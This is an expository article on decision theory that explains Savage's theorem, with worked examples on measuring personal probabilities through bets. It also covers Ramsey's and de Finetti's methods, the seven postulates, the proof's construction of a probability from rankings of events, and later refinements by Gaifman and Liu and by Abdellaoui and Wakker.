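# Savage's theorem and the problem of determining one's subjective probabilities

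## What is a subjective probability, and why is it hard to measure?

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something is true, written as a number from 0 to 1 and obeying the laws of probability. A walker who gives rain this afternoon a probability of 0.3 thinks it is more likely to stay dry than to rain. Her neighbour, who has read the same forecast, gives rain a probability of 0.5. On the subjective view, both may be reasonable, and there need not be a correct probability of rain that one of them has missed.

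Other views of probability leave less room for such disagreement. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) distinguished three families of views. On an objectivistic view, probabilities apply to repeatable processes, such as coin tosses, and people can learn about them only by observing repetitions. On a necessary view, probability is a logical relation between a proposition and the evidence for it, and is the same for everybody. Savage held the third view, which he called personalistic, so his term for a subjective probability is personal probability.

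In the same book, Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under exactly one probability measure (an assignment of probabilities to events). Such a person therefore has a probability for rain, in Savage's sense, even if they have never thought of a number, though finding that number is a separate problem.

### A decision with numbers

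*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She wants to have it with her only if it rains.

A state is a full description of how the uncertain facts might turn out, and exactly one state is true. Two states are enough here, rain and dry. An event is a set of states. For example, if any of the dozen eggs in a carton may be rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event that exactly one egg is rotten contains twelve of them. A consequence is what happens to the person, described in every respect she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so "carry the umbrella" is the act that assigns a sheltered walk to rain and a pointless burden to dry.

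Suppose she is also unsure whether the umbrella will survive the wind. Savage handles this kind of ignorance by adding states. In his example, a cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. The cook should therefore distinguish four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten, and one rotten egg may or may not be enough to spoil the omelette.

The walker's preference relation is her ranking of the acts. It is complete if she can rank any two of them, ties included. Her utility is a numerical scale of how much she values each consequence. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Suppose her utilities are these:

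| Act | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 (sheltered, hands full) | 8 (hands full for nothing) |
| Leave it at home | 0 (soaked) | 10 (dry, hands free) |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which she would get it. If her probability of rain is 0.3, the two sums are:

- carry: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4
- leave: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

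So she carries the umbrella. If the probability of rain is 0.2, carrying it has expected utility 7.6 and leaving it has 8.0, so she leaves it at home. If the probability of rain is p, carrying it has expected utility 8 − 2p and leaving it has 10 − 10p. The two are equal at p = 0.25, and she is better off carrying it when p is higher.

### Why a price does not reveal a belief

An observer sees the walker set out with an umbrella and wants to know how likely she thinks rain is. If he knew her utilities, he could conclude that her probability is at least 0.25. But he does not know them. She may not much mind getting wet, so that being soaked has a utility of 5 for her instead of 0. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 10 − 5p, and her taking it implies that her probability of rain is at least two thirds.

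Bets look more promising because the prize is a sum of money that anyone can count, but the price a person puts on a bet depends on her utility for money as well as her probability. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the lowest price at which she would sell it is $25. If her utility is proportional to money, her probability of rain is 0.25. But if she owns nothing except the ticket and her utility for x dollars is √x, then $25 has a utility of 5 and $100 has a utility of 10. Her probability p must then satisfy p × 10 = 5, so it is 0.5.

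Savage retells a case from the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in which a pauper has a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli asked whether the pauper would be a fool to sell the ticket for 9,000, and plainly he would not. Selling at that price wouldn't show that he doubts the odds, because a sure 9,000 ducats would transform his life, and the second 10,000 would do less for him than the first.

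The difficulty fits into one line. Suppose a person is indifferent between having Z for certain and a bet that yields X if an event happens and Y if it does not. If that person maximises expected utility, then

u(Z) = p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(Y),

where u is utility and p is the probability of the event. An observer who knows only that the two options are tied has one equation, with both p and the utilities unknown. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, describes the task as untangling the contributions that a person's beliefs and desires make to their choices. Further observations help only if somebody arranges them so that one of the unknowns drops out or is already fixed.

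### Ramsey, de Finetti and the others

"Truth and Probability", an essay that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 and that was published posthumously in 1931, considers whether we could simply ask people how strongly they believe something. Ramsey thought that strength of belief could not be the strength of a feeling, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He took it to be how far a person is prepared to act on the belief. But actions depend on desires as well as beliefs, so he had to find a way to separate the two. Bradley reconstructs his method in four steps.

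To find a probability without knowing any utilities, Ramsey first needs an event that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as Bradley's example of a dust storm on Mars. Suppose the person prefers prize X to prize Y and is offered two bets. One gives X if there is a storm and Y if there is not, and the other swaps the prizes. If the person is indifferent between the bets, they must assign the storm a probability of one half, because otherwise one bet would give them a better chance of X.

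The second and third steps use this event as a ruler. Something that the person values exactly as much as an even bet between X and Y lies halfway between them in utility, and by repeating the halving Ramsey can mark off a scale as finely as he likes. The last step returns to the event of interest, such as rain. With the utilities in hand, the equation above rearranges to

p = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

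Suppose X is at 10 on the scale and Y is at 0. If the person would exchange the bet on rain for something at 3, their probability of rain is 0.3.

The method works only for somebody who already weighs utilities by probabilities. Ramsey knew this, and regarded the assumption that people do so as a useful approximation to the truth. Bradley defends him by arguing that measuring belief, given a theory of choice, is a different task from justifying the theory. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, also describes the essay as a proposal for measurement. This seems right as a defence of the measuring method, but, as Bradley concedes, it leaves Ramsey with a weaker argument that degrees of belief *ought* to obey the laws of probability.

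Bruno de Finetti independently reached similar ideas in Italy at about the same time. According to Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, he had a complete exposition by April 1928 and was the first of the two to publish, in 1930, with fuller accounts in 1931 and 1937. His method of measurement is simpler. A psychologist asks a person to name a number q, called a betting quotient, for an event, and then chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative. The person pays q × S and receives S if the event happens. De Finetti takes q as the person's degree of belief.

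Suppose someone names 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. With a stake of $10 on each, they pay $12 and are certain to get back $10. Quotients of 0.3 and 0.5 also guarantee a loss, since the psychologist can make both stakes negative, pay out $8 and collect $10. The person escapes a sure loss only if the two numbers add up to 1. Roberto Torretti, introducing his Spanish translation of de Finetti's *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*, states the general result that de Finetti and Ramsey both found: people can avoid exposing themselves to a certain loss only if their estimates follow the rules of probability. De Finetti calls such estimates coherent. The test is fairly weak, since quotients of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain pass it, and so do 0.9 and 0.1.

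De Finetti's early bets were in money, so the problem of the pauper arises again. One remedy is to keep the stakes small, because almost any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short range. Ramsey objected that small stakes introduce a "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies thinks a psychologist can find a sum large enough to hold the person's attention and small enough to do no damage. He prefers this to Ramsey's scale of utility, which he considers practically unattainable. Savage was less satisfied, pointing out that the betting approach has to assume either infinitesimal stakes or a utility that is linear in money.

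In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved the opposite problem. They took the probabilities as given, as they are for a fair die or a well-run lottery, and worked out a person's utilities from their preferences among gambles. Gilboa (2009) notes in *Savage's Theorem* that von Neumann and Morgenstern obtain utilities from probabilities, while de Finetti obtains probabilities from utilities, and that the two results together do not give a complete account. Someone who starts with neither probabilities nor utilities cannot use either result to find them.

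Savage begins only with a ranking of acts and recovers both the probability and the utility from it. He first shows how a choice can reveal which of two events a person thinks more probable. Suppose a man has taken two eggs from the icebox, one brown and one white, and an experimenter wants to know which he thinks more likely to be good. The experimenter asks him to pick one and promises him a dollar if it turns out good. The experimenter will also replace both eggs with two that are guaranteed to be good, whatever happens, so the man has no other interest in which egg he picks. Whatever a dollar is worth to him, it is worth the same on either egg, so his choice depends only on which egg he thinks more likely to be good.

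This gives the experimenter an order, brown ahead of white, but no numbers. Turning a whole system of such comparisons into numbers requires Savage's further axioms and most of his proof.

### Three tasks

A person who asks for a probability might want one of three things. The first is to measure a probability that somebody already has. Ramsey's four steps do this, assuming that somebody has definite preferences.

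The second is to get the person to report the probability truthfully. A bookmaker may have a firm opinion about a race and still have reason to misstate it. Gillies shows that the same problem arises with de Finetti's bets. A person who knew that the stake would be positive would gain by naming a low quotient, since the quotient sets the price, and one who knew that it would be negative would gain by naming a high one. The psychologist therefore chooses the sign of the stake after the person has named the quotient. Gillies compares the person to a share dealer who does not know whether a customer wants to buy or sell, and so has no reason to quote a price above or below his real valuation. Statisticians have since devised payments, called proper scoring rules, that serve the same purpose.

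The third task is to form a probability in the first place. De Finetti used to have his students name betting quotients for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. Gillies reports that the porter was nearly always the most successful, because he knew more about football than anyone else. The betting scheme drew a number from every participant, but the porter had not learned about football from it, and it would not have helped a student who knew nothing about the teams decide what to think.

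Savage had this difficulty himself. His postulates imply that he can determine, to any degree of accuracy, his probability that the next president will be a Democrat, yet he wrote, "I cannot really determine that number with great accuracy". He seems to have had no exact probability to report.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) go much further in *Rationality of belief*. They argue that the Bayesian approach, applied to a description of every possible source of uncertainty, is "inherently incapable of describing the formation of prior beliefs". A prior is the probability a person holds before taking the evidence in question into account. Their example is a student who is certain that he is a supremely gifted economist. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout, yet most people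 would call him deluded.

### Existence and calculation

Savage's theorem is an existence proof, and existence proofs differ in how much they help us find the thing they prove exists. For example, in a room of 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible birthdays, counting 29 February. But this proof doesn't identify the people who share one, so we would have to ask people their birthdays to find out.

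Other existence proofs do contain a method for finding the thing they prove exists. Consider the equation x³ + x − 1 = 0. The left side is −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1, and it rises continuously in between, so it equals zero at exactly one point. One standard proof finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval. At x = 0.5 the left side is −0.375, which is still negative, so the solution lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.75 it is about +0.17, so the solution lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Ten halvings locate the solution to within a thousandth, and further halvings give more decimals.

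Similarly, as Savage observed, a person could in principle work out anything they do not know about π by logic alone. But no amount of logic will produce the walker's probability of rain. A halving search for it would need her help. Someone could offer her a choice between $100 if it rains and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 2 chance of $100. If she takes the ticket, her probability is below one half, and the next ticket has a 1 in 4 chance. If she then prefers the bet on rain, the next ticket has a 3 in 8 chance. The search can continue for as long as she can say which she prefers.

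## What does Savage's theorem assume, and how does its proof build a probability?

The lottery tickets in that search had known chances. Savage assumes no such tickets, so he has to build a scale for measuring probability from the ranking of acts itself. He does this with seven postulates about the ranking, labelled P1 to P7.

### The seven postulates

In the postulates below, f ≽ g means that the person likes act f at least as much as act g, f ≻ g means that they strictly prefer f, and f ~ g means that they are indifferent. For an event E, fEh is the act that has the consequences of f in the states in E and those of h in all other states. A consequence x also stands for the constant act that yields x in every state, so x ≻ y means that the person would rather have x for certain than y for certain. The first six postulates are close to the versions in *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui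 and Wakker, 2020), which are more compact than Savage's own.

P1 (ordering) requires that the person can rank any two acts, ties included, and that the ranking is transitive. In symbols, f ≽ g or g ≽ f for all f and g, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. For example, a walker who prefers an umbrella to a raincoat and a raincoat to nothing also prefers the umbrella to nothing.

P2, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same consequences outside an event, the choice between them does not depend on those shared consequences. In symbols, fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′. For example, if two bets both pay $5 in dry weather, raising the $5 to $50 in both should not change which one the walker prefers.

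Under P3 (stable tastes), a person ranks two consequences the same way within any event that is not null. An event is null if the person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event, which amounts to treating it as virtually impossible. In symbols, if E is not null, then x ≽ y if and only if xEh ≽ yEh. For example, if the walker prefers $10 to $5, she also prefers $10 to $5 in the event of rain.

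P4 (beliefs independent of prizes) requires that the event on which the person would rather stake a prize not depend on the prize. In symbols, if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′. For example, someone who would rather stake a dollar prize on rain than on snow would also rather stake a penny prize on rain.

P5 (something matters) is the assumption that the person prefers some consequence x to another consequence y, written x ≻ y. For example, the walker would rather be dry than soaked.

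Under P6 (small events), if the person prefers f to g, then for any consequence x, however good or bad, the set S of all states can be divided into finitely many events so small that substituting x on any one of them, in either act, does not change the preference. In symbols, if f ≻ g, there is a partition {E₁, …, Eₙ} of S such that xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i. For example, the walker still prefers to take the umbrella even if taking it means she will die if a certain coin lands heads forty times in a row.

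P7 (dominance for acts with many consequences) is the assumption that if f is at least as good as every consequence that g might have, then f is at least as good as g, and the same holds with the ranking reversed. In symbols, if f ≽ g(s) given B for every state s in B, then f ≽ g given B, where "f ≽ g given B" means that fBh ≽ gBh. (By P2, the choice of h makes no difference.) For example, if the walker prefers a lift to every walk home she might get, long or short, then she prefers the lift to walking.

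Savage illustrated the idea behind P2 with a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. He thought it too loose to serve as a postulate because it refers to what the businessman would do if he knew the winner, and the theory has no terms for knowledge.

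Most writers now use "sure-thing principle" for P2 alone, but the businessman's reasoning supports P3 as well. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) proves that, given P1, each postulate is equivalent to a form of case-by-case reasoning. For P2, the person divides the states into several events and compares f with g on one event at a time, holding everything else fixed. If f is at least as good every time, it must be at least as good overall. For P3, the person reasons the same way about acts that have only one consequence on each event, and compares those consequences.

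### The theorem

From P1 to P7, Savage proved that there are a probability measure P on the events and a utility function u on the consequences such that

f ≽ g if and only if E[u(f)] ≥ E[u(g)],

where E[u(f)] is the expected utility of f, calculated with P. Only one probability measure will do. The utility function is unique up to its scale and origin, so if u works, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. In the umbrella example, the utilities 6, 8, 0 and 10 could become 62, 66, 50 and 70 without affecting any choice. Probabilities have no such freedom, because the whole set of states must have probability 1. (The uniqueness of P does depend on giving each consequence the same utility in every state, which leaves room for doubt about whether P is what the person believes.)

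The measure is finitely additive, meaning that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities when A and B cannot both happen. Savage did not require this for infinite collections of events. Any event also contains a part with exactly half its probability, or a third, or any other fraction, so there must be infinitely many states.

Savage's postulates imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Savage did not know this in 1954, and he chose not to assume such limits because unbounded penalties are convenient in statistics. In the second edition, he reports that he and Peter Fishburn had since discovered the implication, to his surprise.

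Much later, Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates. Frahm and Hartmann (2023) corrected the note's wording of P5 and P6, but the result stood because the proof uses neither. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that none of the remaining six can be derived from the others. For instance, a person who is certain that one state is true, and ranks acts only by what they yield in that state, violates P6 but satisfies all the other postulates.

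But P3's redundancy depends on P7. Abdellaoui and Wakker point out that P3 is still needed if acts can have only finitely many consequences. The construction of the probability uses only such acts and does not use P7.

### From a staked prize to a ranking of events

The first step extends the choice between the two eggs to any two events. Take a prize x and a worse consequence y. Event A is not more probable than event B, written A ≼ B, if the person likes the bet on B at least as much as the bet on A:

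A ≼ B if and only if xBy ≽ xAy.

P5 guarantees that there is a prize worth having, and P4 guarantees that changing the prize wouldn't change which event the person would rather bet on. Savage admitted that real people might violate P4 for an innocent reason. A man might not bother to think carefully about his eggs when the prize is a penny, and then change his mind when it is a dollar. Savage dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

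The second step is to show that this ranking behaves as a ranking by probability should. Savage calls a ranking of events a qualitative probability if it meets three conditions:

1. It ranks any two events, and is transitive.
2. If D has no states in common with B or C, then B ≼ C if and only if (B or D) ≼ (C or D).
3. No event is less probable than the impossible event, and the set of all states is more probable than the impossible event.

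P1 gives the first condition directly, since a ranking of events is a ranking of bets. The second follows from P2. Suppose that B, C and D are wins for three different horses in a race, and that someone would rather bet on C than on B. If D occurs, both bets lose, so their consequences agree there. Now suppose that both bets also pay out if D occurs. Their consequences still agree on D, so by P2 the person would rather bet on "C or D" than on "B or D". The third condition holds because a chance of a prize is never worse than no chance (P3), and the prize for certain is better than no prize (P5).

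One might hope that any ranking that meets these conditions could be turned into numbers. De Finetti had asked whether this was so when the number of states is finite. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that it is not, with an example that needs only five states. A ranking can meet all three conditions and include these four comparisons, in which the numbers name the states:

- {4} is less probable than {1, 3}
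- {2, 3} is less probable than {1, 4}
- {1, 5} is less probable than {3, 4}
- {1, 3, 4} is less probable than {2, 5}

If the states had numerical probabilities that fit this ranking, the four left-hand sides would add up to less than the four right-hand sides. But states 1, 3 and 4 appear twice on each side, and states 2 and 5 once, so the totals are equal and no set of probabilities fits the ranking.

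### Dividing the states into nearly equal parts

P6 excludes such cases by requiring many more events. Applied to bets, it implies that if B is less probable than C, one can divide S into finitely many events such that B combined with any one of them is still less probable than C.

Savage defends this with a coin. Suppose you would definitely rather stake a prize on C than on B. If the coin is tossed enough times, you would surely still prefer to bet on C, even if the bet on B also paid out on any one particular sequence of heads and tails. This holds even if you don't think the coin is fair. De Finetti and the mathematician Bernard Koopman had instead assumed that S can be divided into any number of *equally* probable events. Savage's assumption is logically stronger in his setting, but he found it easier to accept, which seems right.

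One drawback of Savage's condition is that it does not allow an event with zero numerical probability to count as more probable than an impossible one. Suppose a marksman fires at a wall on which someone has drawn an ideal line with no width. The tip of the bullet could land exactly on the line, so Koopman would say that this is more probable than something impossible, even though its numerical probability is zero. Savage replied that how to idealise a real dot and a real band of paint is a matter of taste, and that he did not think a person would distinctly prefer to bet on the line.

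The same assumption excludes infinitely good and infinitely bad consequences. Pascal held that salvation is infinitely good. People sometimes talk of death as infinitely bad, but Savage observes that nobody who would risk crossing a street to greet a friend can really think it is.

The third step is to divide S into n parts as nearly equal in probability as the proof requires. Savage calls a partition almost uniform if, for every r, no r of its parts are together more probable than any r + 1 of them. To get such partitions, he shows how to halve an event. He divides it into two large pieces and a leftover, chosen so that either large piece, with the leftover added, is at least as probable as the other. He then moves most of the leftover into the two pieces, and repeats. Each new leftover is at most half as probable as the one before. After infinitely many rounds, he combines everything that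 has gone into each piece and gives whatever remains to one of them. The result is two equally probable halves, and repeated halving gives 4 parts, then 8, then 16, and eventually any power of two.

We can get partitions into other numbers of parts by grouping equal events. For example, ten halvings produce 1,024 equal events, which we can group into ten parts, six with 102 events each and four with 103. Any three of these parts contain at most 309 of the small events, while any four contain at least 408. In the same way, any r parts contain fewer small events than any r + 1 parts, for every r from one to nine, so the partition is almost uniform.

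### Counting the parts

In the fourth step, numbers appear. Let k(B, n) be the largest number of parts, out of n, whose union is not more probable than B. Savage shows that any probability measure that fits the ranking must satisfy

(k(B, n) − 1)/n ≤ P(B) ≤ (k(B, n) + 2)/n.

The parts have an average probability of 1/n, so the r + 1 smallest total at most (r + 1)/n. The r largest parts cannot exceed the total of the r + 1 smallest, because the partition is almost uniform. By the same argument in reverse, the r smallest parts total at least (r − 1)/n. B is at least as probable as some k parts together, which gives the lower limit, and less probable than any k + 1 parts together, which gives the upper limit.

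Suppose the walker is wondering whether her umbrella will survive the wind. Someone is about to draw a number from 000 to 999, and she is indifferent about which number wins her a given prize. The first digit of the number divides the states into 10 parts, the first two digits into 100, and all three into 1,000. In each division, the parts are equally probable for her because of her indifference, though nobody has told her the chances.

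With ten parts, she would rather stake the prize on the umbrella than on any eight first digits, but she would choose nine first digits over the umbrella. So k is 8. Suppose that she answers in the same way for the finer partitions, and the results are these:

| Parts (n) | k(B, n) | Lower limit, (k − 1)/n | Upper limit, (k + 2)/n | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
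| 1,000 | 836 | 0.835 | 0.838 | 0.836 |

The limits are always 3/n apart, which is wider than necessary here because they allow for parts of slightly different sizes. With exactly equal parts, the probability must be between k/n and (k + 1)/n, so the last row puts it between 0.836 and 0.837. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* use 2ⁿ equal parts instead, so each new partition halves the interval, as each new lottery ticket did in the earlier search.

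Savage defines P(B) as the limit of k(B, n)/n as n grows. He proves that the limit exists by comparing a partition into m parts and one into n parts with a third into mn parts. He must also check that P is a probability. If B and C cannot both happen, k(B or C, n) differs from k(B, n) + k(C, n) by at most 2. Divided by n, this difference goes to 0 as n grows, so P(B or C) = P(B) + P(C).

Uniqueness follows from the limits in the table. If two measures both fitted the ranking, the probabilities they assigned to any event would lie in the same interval of width 3/n for every n, so they would be equal.

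The proof uses P6 again to show that P assigns different values to any two events that the person does not consider equally probable. Suppose that B is less probable than C. By P6, some event that is not null can be added to B so that the enlarged event is still less probable than C. The added event has positive probability, because finitely many events that are each less probable than it cover S. So P(B) is strictly less than P(C).

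### From probability to utility

Once he has probabilities, Savage can follow von Neumann and Morgenstern. He first proves that the person is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same consequences with the same probabilities. For example, the person doesn't care whether a prize with probability 0.3 depends on the weather or on the number drawn.

He can then assign utilities. In the umbrella example, the best consequence, being dry with hands free, has a utility of 1, and the worst, being soaked, has a utility of 0. The utility of any consequence in between is the one probability p at which the person is indifferent between that consequence for certain and an act that yields the best consequence with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the walker is indifferent between being sheltered with her hands full and a 0.6 chance of the best consequence, then being sheltered with her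 hands full has a utility of 0.6. This was the 6 in the earlier table, which used a scale from 0 to 10.

It remains to show that she ranks whole acts by expected utility. Abdellaoui and Wakker do this by substitution. Suppose that her probability of rain is 0.3. If she carries the umbrella, she is sheltered in the rain, which is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of the best consequence, and has her hands full for nothing in the dry, which is as good as a 0.8 chance. By P2, she can replace each consequence with its equivalent without changing how much she likes the act. Carrying the umbrella is therefore as good as a single chance of the best consequence, with probability

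0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74.

In the same way, leaving the umbrella at home is as good as a 0.70 chance of the best consequence. Each act is now matched to a chance of the same consequence, so she prefers the act with the higher chance. These chances are the expected utilities, 7.4 and 7.0, divided by ten.

So far this covers acts with finitely many consequences. P7 extends it to the rest.

### Demands of rationality and demands for more acts

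Savage offered his postulates mainly as standards of consistency, comparable to the rules of logic. This is most persuasive for P1 and P2. He says that if he noticed he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he would feel uncomfortable in much the same way as if he found that some of his beliefs contradicted one another, and that he never found it difficult to reverse one of the three preferences. This defends transitivity. Completeness, the other half of P1, is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality, because someone who cannot rank two acts has not contradicted themselves. Savage considered a theory that leaves some acts unranked, but conjectured that it would be unproductive.

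The businessman's reasoning supports P2, but Baccelli and Hartmann report that many theorists regard it as the most contentious of the requirements specific to uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg devised well-known choices in which many people violate P2.

P6 is a different kind of assumption, because a person can violate it without being inconsistent. Suppose the only uncertainty is the roll of a die, and someone gives each of the six states a probability of 1/6 and maximises expected utility. They prefer a bet on "one or two" to a bet on "three". P6 requires that the states can be divided so finely that adding any one piece to the second bet still leaves the first bet better. But the smallest piece is a whole face of the die, and adding "four" makes the two bets equally good. The person violates P6 only because there are too few events. Abdellaoui and Wakker note that P1 to P5 are necessary for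 expected utility, meaning that everyone who maximises it satisfies them, while P6 is not.

Savage makes two other structural assumptions that are not among his postulates. One is that every function from states to consequences counts as an act. In his omelette problem, the cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. There are two states and six possible consequences, so there are 6² = 36 functions, and the cook must rank them all, although only three of them are available options.

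The other assumption, which follows from the first, is that every consequence has a constant act that yields it in every state. Six of the 36 functions are constant acts. One of them yields a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that the cook might be able to imagine this miracle but would also have to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside real possibilities. Their other example is a traveller whose flight may be cancelled. "Arriving by plane at a certain time" is a consequence of going to the airport if the flight leaves as usual. The traveller would also have to say how good it would be to arrive by that plane when the flight has been cancelled.

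Savage could not easily avoid this by describing consequences more loosely, because loosely described consequences can violate P3. In his example, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic would not be near water. If owning each item is a consequence, these preferences violate P3. Savage replies that buying either item is an act, and that the consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. This preserves P3 but makes the constant acts stranger, since one of them now provides a refreshing swim at a picnic with no water. This seems the most serious of the structural problems, because a person cannot solve it by thinking harder about their preferences.

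### Weaker structural assumptions

Gaifman and Liu show that the theorem needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, rather than one for every consequence, at least for acts with finitely many consequences. The two could be getting a dollar and not getting one, since it is easy to imagine either happening in any state.

Constructing the probability requires only two constant acts, because it uses only one prize. To assign utilities, Gaifman and Liu consider each consequence only in the states where it can occur. Suppose that the sixth egg is good with probability 0.8, and that the better constant act has a utility of 1 and the worse one a utility of 0. Consider an act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and the worse constant act's consequence if it is rotten. If the cook likes this as much as a 0.6 chance of the better constant act's consequence and a 0.4 chance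 of the worse one's, then the omelette has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This method does not require the cook to imagine a good omelette made from a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu do not extend it to acts with infinitely many consequences, but they argue that a theory of personal decisions does not need such acts.

Their other result avoids an assumption behind Savage's infinite halving process. To combine the pieces from infinitely many rounds, Savage has to assume that any infinite sequence of events can be joined into a single event. He conceded that this might seem peculiar in a theory that requires probabilities to add up only for finite collections. Gaifman and Liu instead stop after finitely many rounds. They divide S into two main parts and a leftover, divide each main part in the same way, and continue, so that after k rounds there are 2ᵏ main parts and 2ᵏ − 1 leftovers. They prove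 that one can redraw the divisions to make the leftovers together as improbable as one likes. Adding all the leftovers to one main part gives an almost uniform partition, and the counting argument works as before.

The construction still gives each event a unique, definite probability. However, an event need not have a part with exactly half its probability, though it will have parts as close to half as anyone could want. Gaifman and Liu describe cases in which there are only countably many events and none of them has a probability of exactly 1/2, 1/3 or any other 1/n.

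Abdellaoui and Wakker weaken P6 itself by replacing it with two conditions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of equally probable events that are not null and have no states in common. Anyone with a probability measure must satisfy this, since infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot add up to 1 or less. The second is a structural condition called solvability. Suppose g is better than f, but f would become better than g if its consequence on some event B improved from y to x. Then there must be a part of B on which the same improvement makes f exactly as good as g.

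Their construction resembles measuring a table with a short stick. They choose an event as the stick and mark off events of the same probability until what is left is less probable than the chosen event. If there are n copies and a leftover, each copy has a probability between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. An event that is at least as probable as k copies, but less probable than k + 1, has a probability between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/n. With 10 copies and k = 8, this is between 0.73 and 0.9. Choosing a less probable event as the stick narrows these limits.

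These conditions allow some cases that Savage's rule out, including the fair die, but only if the person distinguishes at most two grades of consequence, such as winning and losing. Abdellaoui and Wakker say it is a matter of taste whether their conditions are more appealing than P6. Their conditions are closer to a measurement someone could carry out.

None of these changes makes a small decision problem enough by itself to determine a probability. Gaifman and Liu point out that preferences usually restrict the probabilities and utilities without determining them when there are only finitely many events, as with the walker's decision to carry her umbrella. To get a single probability, she has to rank many other acts, such as taking a prize if it rains or taking the same prize on 300 of the three-digit numbers, whether or not anyone ever offers them to her.

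## Can the proof be followed as a procedure for finding a person's probabilities?

If someone's preferences satisfy the postulates exactly, an interviewer can use a coin, a prize and a few questions to find her probability for an event.

### Ten comparisons

An interviewer wants to find a person's probability that the next president of the United States will be a Democrat. He is going to toss a coin ten times, and he numbers the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails from 1 to 1,024.

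The interviewer needs the person to regard all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses as equally probable. Giving heads a probability of one half on the first toss doesn't guarantee this. Savage points out that someone might also give heads one half on a trick penny, convinced that it either always lands heads or always lands tails. She might then give ten heads a probability of one half, ten tails the same, and the other 1,022 sequences zero. So the interviewer has to ask about whole sequences. Comparing each with the next would take 1,023 questions, but he would need to ask them only once, and could then use the same coin for any event.

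Now he offers her two bets for the same $100. One pays if a Democrat wins. The other pays if the coin produces one of the first 512 sequences. If she prefers the bet on the Democrat, her probability for that event is above one half, and he next offers her the first 768 sequences. Each answer halves the range that remains. Suppose that her answers are these:

| Comparison | Winning sequences | Their probability | She would rather bet on | Remaining range |
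|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.5000 | the Democrat | 0.5000 to 1 |
| 2 | 768 | 0.7500 | the coin | 0.5000 to 0.7500 |
| 3 | 640 | 0.6250 | the coin | 0.5000 to 0.6250 |
| 4 | 576 | 0.5625 | the Democrat | 0.5625 to 0.6250 |
| 5 | 608 | 0.5938 | the coin | 0.5625 to 0.5938 |
| 6 | 592 | 0.5781 | the Democrat | 0.5781 to 0.5938 |
| 7 | 600 | 0.5859 | the coin | 0.5781 to 0.5859 |
| 8 | 596 | 0.5820 | the coin | 0.5781 to 0.5820 |
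| 9 | 594 | 0.5801 | the coin | 0.5781 to 0.5801 |
| 10 | 593 | 0.5791 | the Democrat | 0.5791 to 0.5801 |

Her probability is between 593/1,024 and 594/1,024, a range about 0.001 wide. With twenty tosses and twenty comparisons, the range would be about a millionth wide. If she is ever indifferent between the two bets, the search ends early with an exact answer.

Halving shortens the counting step in the proof, which would have taken 594 questions counting up from one sequence. The interviewer can skip questions because her ranking of events is transitive. If she would rather bet on the Democrat than on 592 sequences, she would also rather bet on the Democrat than on any 591 of them.

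P6 guarantees that suitable partitions exist without identifying one, and the coin provides one. The theorem therefore contains a method for this person, but she has to supply every entry in the fourth column herself.

### Hesitation and indifference

Savage could not complete such a table himself, since he could find his own probability of a Democratic president only roughly. He decided that he could not excuse this by saying that every useful theory in science is inexact, including geometry and relativity. A physical theory's predictions about the world can be nearly right, but his theory is a code of consistency that a person applies to their own decisions, and he knew of no account of what it would mean for such a code to be almost true.

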